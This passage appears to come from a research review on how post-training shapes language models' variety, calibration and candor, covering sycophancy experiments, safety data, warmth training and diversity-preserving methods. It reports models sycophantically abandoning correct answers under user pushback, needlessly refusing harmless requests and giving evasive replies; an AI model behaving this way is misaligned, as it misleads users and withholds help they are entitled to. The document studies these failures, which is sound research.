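Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already responded to claims in the prompt, and the models were influenced more by a professor than by an unreliable stranger. The researchers made ten such comparisons between sources in each base model and its finished descendants, on all four datasets. The direction of the effect matched in 196 of 200 cases, which is good evidence that this ranking of sources comes from pretraining.

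Part of the push comes from the mere mention of an option, though, rather than from trust in the speaker. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Post-training strengthened deference in some model families. In the base models, a claim from the user or a professor pushed the answer about one unit of log-odds further toward the option than merely mentioning it did. In the finished versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this difference grew to between two and four units, while the Llama 3.1 family changed little.

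The contrast was sharper when the user objected after the model had answered. Three base models could be tested this way. When the objection was only "Are you sure?", they gave up at most 20% of their right answers at any level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of its least firmly held ones. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firmly held right answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. This capitulation was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

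Models gave way much more often when the objection named another answer. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had otherwise answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61% to 100%. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's claim as evidence would give way less often when it was more confident. The finished Qwen2.5 did show this pattern, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

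Some kinds of capitulation occur without post-training. When the user named another answer, Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half the questions, whether its original answer had a small or large lead. The finding that capitulation comes from post-training is therefore strongest for objections that don't name another answer.

### Why the studies disagree about base models

Yang et al. and Yao et al. agree that sycophancy is already well established after SFT and that preference training can increase or reduce it. On SycEval, DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers and Olmo 3 slightly more likely. Yao et al. saw the same contrast between Tülu 3 and the older OLMo 2.

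SycEval and Yao and colleagues' test with a bare objection give different results for base models. On SycEval, base models dropped right answers in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than the same models after SFT. In Yao and colleagues' test, base models mostly kept their right answers. The tests apply different kinds of pressure. Every challenge that counts toward this SycEval score names a wrong answer, and half of these challenges come before the question, so the score includes both deference to claims and capitulation.

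The prompts may explain some of the remaining difference. Researchers have to write the conversation in a form that a base model can continue, so Yang and colleagues wrote it as plain text. After the user objected to an earlier answer, the text ended with the label "Revised Answer:". A new answer is a natural continuation of that label, even if the objection has little effect on the model.

Yao and colleagues instead put the base models into the chat format of their finished versions. They had to exclude OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection. Here too, the other base models may have kept their answers partly because repeating earlier text is a natural continuation. Neither format shows how a base model would defend its answer as an assistant, because it has not learned to be one.

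SycEval's overall scores also combine mathematics and medicine, where SFT had different effects. In mathematics, SFT made all three models less likely to drop right answers. In medicine, the rate of dropping right answers rose from 66% to 86% for SmolLM3 and from 61% to 80% for Tülu 3, and hardly changed for Olmo 3. The medical results are closer to Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training increases capitulation. The subjects may differ because a trained model can redo a calculation but can't check a medical fact in the same way.

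Another disagreement is harder to explain. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and finished models the same prompts containing misleading cues, such as a user's guess or an invented earlier answer from the model. In four of five families, the cues led the base model to change at most 4% as many right answers as the finished model. In OLMo 2, the share of right answers that changed rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

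In contrast, Yao and colleagues found that finished models usually changed fewer answers than base models when a claim came before the question, because the finished models had larger leads. They used four of the same five model families. Gupta and colleagues included several other kinds of cue, which may account for part of the difference. The chat format alone probably doesn't explain it, since Yao and colleagues found that the format changed the push by at most 1.3 units in base models. Testing the same base models with both sets of prompts would help show why the results differ.

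Qwen2.5 was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' results, as its base model changed more answers than its finished version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the result but could not test it. If they are right, a base model can learn an assistant's behavior from its pretraining data, before any post-training.

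### How much preference training can add

Preference training can still be harmful, even though Yang and colleagues found a small average effect. In Olmo 3, DPO raised the SycEval score by only 3.3 points, but it more than doubled capitulation in the experiments by Blank and colleagues described earlier. Those experiments used questions that every model had answered correctly and mostly short objections that didn't name another answer. The SFT model resisted most of these objections, which left more room to detect an increase. When Blank and colleagues tried objections that named a wrong answer, every model capitulated more often.

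Training the model through SFT to imitate the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's effect on capitulation. Six other methods that, like DPO, learn from both preferred and rejected answers raised capitulation at least as much as DPO did. This is strong evidence that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers can make a model less candid, at least with the data used for Olmo 3. Models reached DPO's level of capitulation only after training on at least 75,000 pairs of answers.

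### When changing an answer is right

A model that never changes its answer isn't candid either. If a user points out an arithmetic error, the model should correct it. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) distinguish changing a position because of new evidence or a new argument from changing it because the user insists or is displeased. In a small test on contested moral and political questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o shifted toward users' views but scored poorly on giving principled reasons. They acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons count as principled.

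Even a bare claim can be a good reason to change an answer if the person making it is usually right. Suppose the model is choosing between two dates and the user picks the right one 79% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the user's choice should multiply the odds of that date by 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, which adds about 1.3 to its log-odds. If the user has independent evidence and the models' probabilities are well calibrated, a model that favors the other date by 1.1 in log-odds should switch, and one that favors it by 4.6 should not. But if post-training has made the second model overconfident, its large lead will also keep it from switching when its answer is wrong.

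SycEval also challenges wrong answers with the right one, so it can test whether models distinguish right corrections from wrong ones. The table shows the rate at which models accepted right corrections minus the rate for wrong ones, in percentage points, calculated from Yang and colleagues' results. A model that accepts both equally often scores zero.

| | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
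|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | +18.1 | +10.9 | +9.8 | +23.7 |
| Olmo 3 | −4.6 | −8.8 | −13.1 | −22.8 |
| Tülu 3 | +12.3 | +15.7 | +50.5 | +37.7 |
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1.4 | +5.7 |
| Olmo 3 | −21.5 | −1.4 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.2 | +5.1 | +12.5 | +12.6 |

DPO made Tülu 3 much better at telling right corrections from wrong ones in mathematics. It became less likely to drop right answers and more likely to fix wrong ones, so the improvement was not just a general reluctance to change answers. Olmo 3 got worse at this at every training stage. Some of that decline may come from the questions rather than the training. When a model solves more problems, only the hardest are left for it to correct, and it may not recognize the right answers to those even when the user supplies them.

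Yao and colleagues describe three things a model should do when someone disagrees with it: keep a firmly held answer if the objection offers no reason or alternative, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and yield less often when it is more confident. None of the versions they tested did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one, and they saw no evident reason why a single training recipe couldn't combine them.

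## Whether the safety content is responsible

Most training stages mix a few examples about harm with many more about mathematics, code and ordinary chat, so knowing which stage made a model less varied or less candid doesn't show which examples caused the change.

### The experiment that would isolate safety content

Developers could test directly whether the safety content is responsible by training two assistants from the same base model with the same methods. One would learn from the full data, including refusals, harmlessness judgements and debiasing examples. For the other, developers would replace those examples with an equal number of ordinary ones. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, that would mean replacing about 4% of the SFT examples and 6% of the DPO pairs.

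Researchers would then score both assistants on diversity, calibration and candor, using prompts that neither would refuse. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full, and few studies come close. Ettinger and colleagues compared small supervised fine-tuning mixes with and without safety examples, but they measured general abilities. Anthropic trained some models only to be helpful and others to be harmless as well, but Kadavath and colleagues tested calibration only in a model trained for both.

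Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) come closest to scoring safety and diversity together, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They took a small Llama model that had been through SFT on ordinary instructions, with no safety data, and used four methods to train it further on data that was more than half safety data and the rest ordinary. Two of the methods, DPO and PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF), appear in many recipes. The others are KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT.

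The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The last column shows how varied in meaning each model's answers were relative to the SFT model's, measured with embeddings.

| | Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | Unsafe answers (DataAdvisor) | Needless refusals (AlpacaEval) | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1% | 91.3% | 1.4% | – |
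| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% | lower |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% | lower |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.9% | lower |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 1.7% | not lower |

All four methods used the same safety data, so the differences between them come from the methods. ORPO kept its variety and was the least safe of the four. Its SFT component may have kept the model close to its starting point, which would explain both results without a trade-off between safety and diversity. The loss of variety also depends on how it is measured. When Janiak and colleagues averaged the embedding score with measures of wording and logic, the methods scored about the same.

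Their design doesn't quite isolate "the incremental effect of introducing safety preference data", as they write that it does, because they added the ordinary preference data at the same time. To separate the two, they would need another set of models trained on the ordinary data alone. They do make one such comparison, with an earlier PPO model trained with a similar recipe but no safety data. That model tended to give long answers, while theirs did not. Safety data may therefore change habits unrelated to harm, though many users would welcome this change.

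### Narrowing where no safety data was used

Models can lose variety without any safety data. Kirk and colleagues found that outputs became less varied after RLHF on a harmless task, summarizing posts. The list of prompts for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has no safety category, yet Karouzos and colleagues found that this stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics problems in the chat version.

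Diversity also fell on tasks where refusals and debiasing should matter little. On grade-school mathematics problems, SFT alone left the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with 36% of the base model's diversity. The finished model kept only 22% in conversations about values and controversial topics. Safety examples may have contributed to that loss, but so may the use of SFT data from only two related teacher models, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest.

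Models can also lose calibration and candor for reasons unrelated to harm. Leng and colleagues made a model more overconfident by using a reward model that favored confident answers, and Blank and colleagues increased capitulation by training on pairs of answers that differed mainly in which Qwen model had written each one. Neither result shows whether safety content makes these losses worse.

### Refusals as the most uniform answers

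The case against safety content starts from how alike refusals are, which suggests that this part of post-training is the most likely to teach a model to give everyone the same answer. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests to two small assistants from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to ordinary requests, but in more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of the Llama model's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

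Uniform refusals do little harm in themselves, since someone who asks for help with a crime doesn't need varied refusals. Most tests of diversity use ordinary prompts, which models rarely refuse, so refusals could explain the measured loss of diversity only if their uniformity carried over to other answers.

Some evidence suggests that the safety content could be responsible. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues measured how strongly different answers to the same harmful requests would push on the last layer of a Llama model during training. A fixed refusal pushed about eight times as hard as a natural answer that explained the problem with the request. If ordinary examples push about as hard as those natural answers, refusals that make up 4% of the data would supply about a quarter of the total push at first. But the effect should fade quickly, because the model learned fixed refusals almost perfectly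 within about 100 training steps. It learned an arbitrary, unrelated sentence just as fast, which suggests that it was memorizing a string rather than learning how to respond to harm.

In an extreme case, safety training without ordinary examples to balance the refusals left a model unable to answer normal requests. *TRACE* (2026) describes a patch that restores safety in models that users have trained further. When either phase of the patch's training lacked ordinary examples, the patched model repeated the same few tokens.

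The evidence for spillover is much weaker when the training data includes plenty of ordinary data, as real training recipes do. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. Replacing fixed refusals with varied explanations made little difference to how closely the models' answers to ordinary requests matched reference answers. This measures quality rather than variety, so it rules out severe damage but not a modest loss of diversity.

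### Needless refusal and evasion

Safety content is most clearly responsible when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. Base models can also refuse requests, according to earlier work cited by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, but post-training makes refusals far more common. A needless refusal is also a failure of candor, because it withholds information the model could have given.

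Researchers have long measured excessive caution with XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, with unsafe requests included for comparison. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare a model trained on fixed refusals with one trained on varied explanations. The two refused safe requests at similar rates, which suggests that uniform refusals and excessive caution are separate problems.

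The low rates of needless refusal that Janiak and colleagues found are only partly reassuring, because most of their harmless requests don't sound dangerous. They also chose a penalty strong enough to keep the model within a KL divergence of about 6 from its starting point. When they let PPO move it further, needless refusals rose steeply. Training hard on a reward that includes safety can therefore make a model overcautious, even if moderate training on the same reward does not.

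Evasion is harder to measure because an evasive answer may look like a balanced one. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic reported that its earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This directly links harmlessness judgements to a loss of candor. Other evasive answers probably come from something else. For example, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned on demonstrations and highly rated samples, tended to tell people that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real.

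Users of commercial systems may also see evasion that training didn't cause. Liu cites audits that found uniform refusals and inconsistent treatment of different languages in systems with moderation filters. Such filters can work outside the model, so someone who tests only the finished product can't tell a filter's refusals from the model's own.

### Playing villains

A novelist who asks for a convincing liar wants the model to adopt a perspective that safety training discourages. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of steerability with 800 characters from existing stories, sorted into four moral levels. The model read a description of the character and the scene, then continued the dialogue. Another language model deducted points for words or actions that didn't fit the character.

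Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Models had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression.

Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models worse at playing villains, but they tested only finished assistants, so they can't separate its effect from that of other training. The scores fit at least as well with a broader explanation, that a general habit of being helpful and honest makes both egoists and villains hard to play. Scores fell most, by 0.43 points, between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. They fell only another 0.09 points for villains. If models mainly avoided harmful content, the drop for villains should have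 been the largest.

A shortage of examples may also contribute. Villains made up only 2.6% of the nearly 55,000 character portrayals from which the researchers drew their test. If villains are equally rare in training data, models have had fewer examples of them to learn from. Giving the same scenes to a base model, with a few sample dialogues to show it the task, would help distinguish these explanations.

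### Debiasing

The best-known study of the drawbacks of debiasing, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing. It compared the 7-billion-parameter base model of Llama 2 with its chat version. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, were almost all women, and had only six personality types and three nationalities among them. Nearly all of their reviews were extremely positive.

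In another test, each model completed the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's accounts of the computer scientist fell into four groups, and their average similarity in wording was 0.35, against 0.16 for the base model. When Mohammadi edited one of the chat model's accounts to continue with "She was not", the model soon returned to one of its usual versions.

These differences are large, but Llama 2 Chat differs from its base model in much more than debiasing. It went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a reward that combined a helpfulness score and a safety score. Any of these could have narrowed its answers. The customer test also put prompts in the chat format, which can reduce variety by itself.

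The results don't look much like the effect of debiasing, either. About 80% of the base model's customers were men. Training against gender bias should have brought the split closer to even, but the chat model produced almost no men at all. Mohammadi's explanation is a version of the argument that rewarding the best answer makes a model's output less varied, and that argument applies equally whether the reward is for safety or for anything else.

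Han (2026) studied debiasing as a separate training stage in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han first trained a Qwen model to write short, plain answers in Korean, then applied DPO with 2,757 pairs about social groups. Han tested the model on 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. These questions don't include enough information to answer them, so the right response is that nobody can tell. For instance, a question might describe two job applicants and ask which one is lazy.

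The share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer is S = A · L, where A is the share that the model answers at all and L is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype. The change between an original model (0) and a trained one (1) is exactly

ΔS = L0 · ΔA + A1 · ΔL.

After debiasing, S was about 9.1 percentage points lower than in the original model. Answering less often contributed −9.6 points, and the change in the mix of answers contributed +0.4. The model gave fewer stereotyped answers because it gave fewer answers overall. Han cautions that this doesn't show that the model's preferences stayed the same, since the original and debiased models answered different sets of questions.

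Declining is correct on these questions, so the change was an improvement. It would be evasive to decline when the text did contain the answer, and Han cites earlier work showing that a model can get a good bias score while doing this. The debiasing stage also had an unwanted effect on ordinary prompts, where the share of answers containing text in a foreign script rose from 4.9% to 20.7%. The experiment didn't measure how varied the answers were, so it doesn't test whether debiasing makes a model less creative.

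### Warmth

There is better evidence that a friendly tone can reduce candor. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five finished assistants, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, on the rewritten replies with SFT.

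They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions came with a statement about the user's feelings, a false belief or both. The table shows how much higher error rates were for the warm models than for the originals.

| Question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| On its own | 7.4 |
| With an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
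| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The first two increases are below the 10-to-30-point range in the paper's abstract, and the other three are near its lower end. On questions without added statements, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), a warm model answers a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina with "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

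Several controls support the conclusion that warmth was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Compared with the originals, these cold models had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in their error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Telling the original models to be warm, without training them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

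The warm models became less candid but refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who noticed only that an assistant had become gentler and less truthful might blame safety training, when the cause was training it to be warm. The experiment started from finished assistants and used fairly simple training, so a developer who also rewarded honest disagreement might get a different result. It also didn't test diversity or calibration.

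### Chat format and response style

Assistants usually receive a user's message between markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers alone make answers more alike. They gave five post-trained models the same tasks twice, once in the full chat format and once as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance between Llama 3's answers doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Each model's network was identical in both conditions, so differences in safety data could not explain the change.

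The markers may cue everything the model learned about being an assistant, including whatever it learned from safety data. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the same SFT examples with and without the chat format. The table gives the average distance between answers, followed by accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

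| | Chat format in training and use | Chat format in training only | No chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday explanations (ELI5) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Longer stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Short stories (ROCStories) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 39% | 24% | 44% |

Using the model without the format it was trained on made its answers more varied but its mathematics much worse. Removing the format from training as well kept some of the extra variety and avoided the drop in mathematics, though one coding score fell. Both models learned from the same examples, including any about safety, so the format must have caused part of the loss of variety. The evidence comes from one small model after SFT, and the gain on short stories was slight.

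The style of the example answers can also affect candor. Before the debiasing stage, Han trained the Qwen model on 519 examples whose answers a program had rewritten to be short and free of lists. The control models were trained on the same prompts with other versions of the answers. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each of three training runs changed the share of unanswerable KoBBQ questions that the model answered anyway.

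| Answers used in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in a short, plain style | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Original long answers | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Original answers, cut short | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Short answers that kept their hedges | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

Models trained on answers in the plain style became slightly more willing to answer when they should have declined, while those trained on the long original answers became less willing. Nothing else in the training had changed, so the style of the answers caused the difference. Han couldn't determine which feature of the style was responsible. Results from the runs with short, hedged answers varied so widely that a single run could have supported almost any conclusion.

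Style training had a larger effect on warnings about risk. When users asked about investments, the original model included the warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as that investors may lose their money, in 27.6% of cases. After style training, the rate was 6.1%. Most of this gap disappeared when Han told both models how long their answers should be. When the limit was 200 characters or less, the original model omitted the warnings about as often as the style-trained one. The loss of candor therefore came mostly from shorter answers, but this result is provisional because Han could not confirm which version of the model had produced each set of answers about investments.

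## Training choices that keep the traits, and what they cost

Yun and colleagues got more varied stories from a model by leaving the chat format out of its training, and Leng and colleagues nearly halved a model's calibration error by changing the reward model. Both results fit the view that the losses in variety and calibration come from particular choices of data and reward. The losses are avoidable if developers can choose differently and still produce an equally helpful and safe assistant.

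A better score on one trait means little without tests of quality and safety. A model can produce varied output by writing nonsense, and it can avoid giving in to users by ignoring them.

The KL penalty is the simplest training choice to change. Giving it a higher weight (beta) keeps a model close to its reference model, which preserves variety but also preserves faults that training should remove. Developers of reasoning models have often weakened or replaced the penalty so that the model can explore. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can raise the share of problems a model solves when given many tries, but it often makes training unstable. The model may then exploit flaws in the reward or do worse on its first try. Other methods therefore change the training objective.

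### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It starts from the formula for the optimum, in which an answer's probability is proportional to p_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Two answers are therefore equally likely when

R(y1) + β · log p_ref(y1) = R(y2) + β · log p_ref(y2).

MARA adjusts the rewards until all good answers meet this condition. The developer first decides which sampled answers count as good, for example those that pass a check. Among these, the method picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model and calls it the anchor. Every other good answer then gets the reward

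R_new(y) = R(anchor) + β · log [ p_ref(anchor) / p_ref(y) ],

so the rarer a good answer was, the larger its bonus. Bad answers keep their old rewards.

In the earlier geometry example, the reference model used algebra nine times as often as a diagram. With a beta of 0.1, the diagram's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 · log 9, or about 1.22. The optimal model then uses the two methods equally often.

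The example treats each method as a single answer, but a real answer is a whole text. MARA makes good texts equally likely, so a method with more possible wordings still appears more often. The result also depends on where the developer sets the quality threshold, because the formula ignores differences in quality above it.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The gain was modest in the chat experiment described earlier.

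### Splitting the KL penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues point out that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be split as

KL = H(p, p_ref) − H(p).

The entropy H(p) is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy H(p, p_ref) is high when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Beta sets the weight of both, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from its reference also weakens the entropy term, which helps keep answers varied.

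Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight and maximises

average reward + α · H(p) − β · H(p, p_ref).

The optimal probability of an answer is proportional to p_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α), so a larger alpha makes a gap in reward matter less. Setting alpha equal to beta gives ordinary RLHF. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the reference model gives both the same probability, and beta is 0.1. Ordinary RLHF then produces the majority's answer 98% of the time. Raising alpha to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the raters' split.

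Raising alpha has the same effect at the optimum as applying a temperature to whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, and a long answer gives many chances to pick a bad one. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code. A temperature on whole answers never changes which of two complete texts is more likely, but raising it still makes poor texts more common. Since there are far more poor texts than good ones, quality eventually falls.

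Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the temperature of a DPO model. It worked best with alpha well below 1, partly because some disagreement among raters is error that a model should not reproduce. The main tests didn't measure how the models responded to harmful requests.

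In a second experiment, on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved as many in 84 tries as DPO did in 128. The more varied model is therefore better for someone who can check many attempts at a hard problem, but anyone who asks only once is better off with the narrower one.

### Choosing different pairs of answers

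Developers can also keep the formula and change the data. When a reward model supplies the judgements for DPO, they usually pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a different pairing, DivPO, in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO prefers the most unusual of the answers near the top of the range of scores and rejects the most common of those near the bottom. Developers can measure how unusual an answer is by the model's own probability for it or by the frequency of its words.

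Suppose a model's coffee jokes score from 0 to 1, with preferred answers drawn from the top 30% of that range and rejected answers from the bottom 30%. A joke about a jealous teapot that scores 0.75 can become the preferred answer ahead of a mugging joke that scores 0.95, because the teapot joke is rarer. The rejected answer might be a badly told mugging joke that scores 0.2. Training on such pairs with DPO teaches the model to favor both quality and rarity.

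Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and job. The original model named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Averaged across names, cities and jobs, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of valid answers for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO. In both the DPO and DivPO versions, the model kept generating new answers as it trained. A reward model gave all three about the same quality score. The test was a favorable one because the researchers trained and tested on the same prompt.

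The loss of quality was clearer when the task was to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With pools that covered 30% of the range, DivPO's answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. Wider pools increased both the variety and the loss of quality.

DivPO also can't bring back an answer the model no longer gives. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) gets the missing answers from the base model. Its method, ReDiPO, starts with a finished assistant and about 5,500 open-ended prompts. The base model and the assistant each write 16 answers per prompt, and the assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. Another language model removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes poor ones.

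The method then pairs only answers with similar reward scores. In each pair, it labels as preferred the answer that is less similar to its nearest neighbor among all the answers to that prompt. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gap in this similarity and trains the assistant on them with ordinary DPO. Because the two answers in a pair are about equally good, the main thing the assistant can learn from them is to be less repetitive.

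The table compares the results for three small models. The first measure comes from NoveltyBench, a test that counts how many of ten answers to a prompt differ in substance. The last measure is the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed precise instructions.

| | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinct answers out of ten** | | | |
| Base model | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
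| Assistant | 2.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Assistant after DivPO | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Assistant after ReDiPO | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| **Unsafe answers to harmful requests** | | | |
| Base model | 41.3% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Assistant | 4.2% | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| Assistant after DivPO | 5.0% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Assistant after ReDiPO | 2.9% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
| **Instructions followed** | | | |
| Base model | 34.9% | 22.9% | 8.9% |
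| Assistant | 81.7% | 82.3% | 74.3% |
| Assistant after DivPO | 83.2% | 82.8% | 60.4% |
| Assistant after ReDiPO | 81.2% | 84.3% | 68.4% |

ReDiPO recovered 55% to 72% of the gap in variety between the assistant and its base model. Unsafe answers did not become more common, and their slight decline was within the margin of error. This is the best direct evidence that an assistant can regain much of its base model's variety without also regaining its unsafe behavior. But quality fell on some measures, with Llama following instructions less often and Qwen's score on a conversation test dropping from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10.

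The choice of pairs mattered most. When Samuel and colleagues paired the same filtered answers at random, Olmo 3 gave only 5.8 distinct answers. DivPO's failure to help is harder to interpret, because Samuel and colleagues tested their own version of this competing method. They also trained on a broad mix of prompts, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same narrow tasks.

In another comparison, on story prompts, a gain in variety came with a loss of safety. DDPO, a method that gives more weight to pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, was trained on stories written by people. It raised Qwen3-4B to 6.8 distinct answers, compared with 5.9 for ReDiPO on the same prompts. But unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 29.6% with DDPO and to 7.5% with ReDiPO. The human-written stories may have caused DDPO's larger increase, since nobody had filtered them the way ReDiPO filters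 its answers.

### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

These methods repair or replace preference training, but SFT accounts for much of the loss in some models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied how that loss changes with model size. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, its genre and the main character's name.

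Larger base models produced more varied stories, but this trend reversed after post-training. Asking for several stories at once helped but didn't close the gap. The researchers attribute the reversal to larger models fitting the SFT examples more closely, and so also learning their narrow range of subjects. In their own training runs, models that fitted the examples better were less varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further. If the pattern holds, developers can't expect bigger models to solve the problem.

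Springer and colleagues propose to separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. In symbols, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

where z is a subject, R is how often the model chooses it and Q is how the model writes about it. SFT should improve Q, but it usually narrows R as well.

Their remedy begins in pretraining. A language model adds short tags to each passage of the training text, such as its topic, location and characters, so the new model learns to predict tags as well as text. In SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It learns to write a good answer for given tags, while the way it chooses tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags such as "Baghdad" and then a story that fits them, and the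 user sees only the story.

A model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 for variety before post-training, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags preserved about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT removed. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3% with the tags and 62.4% with ordinary SFT, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics was a point higher with the tags. When the researchers switched off the tags during use, variety fell to 7.01.

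This method is expensive because a developer has to tag the pretraining text and train a new model on it. Adding tags only during SFT gave little benefit. The experiments stopped after SFT, and DPO or reinforcement learning could still narrow the model's choice of tags. The experiments also used models with at most 2.5 billion parameters and included no safety tests.

### Moving diversity up or down

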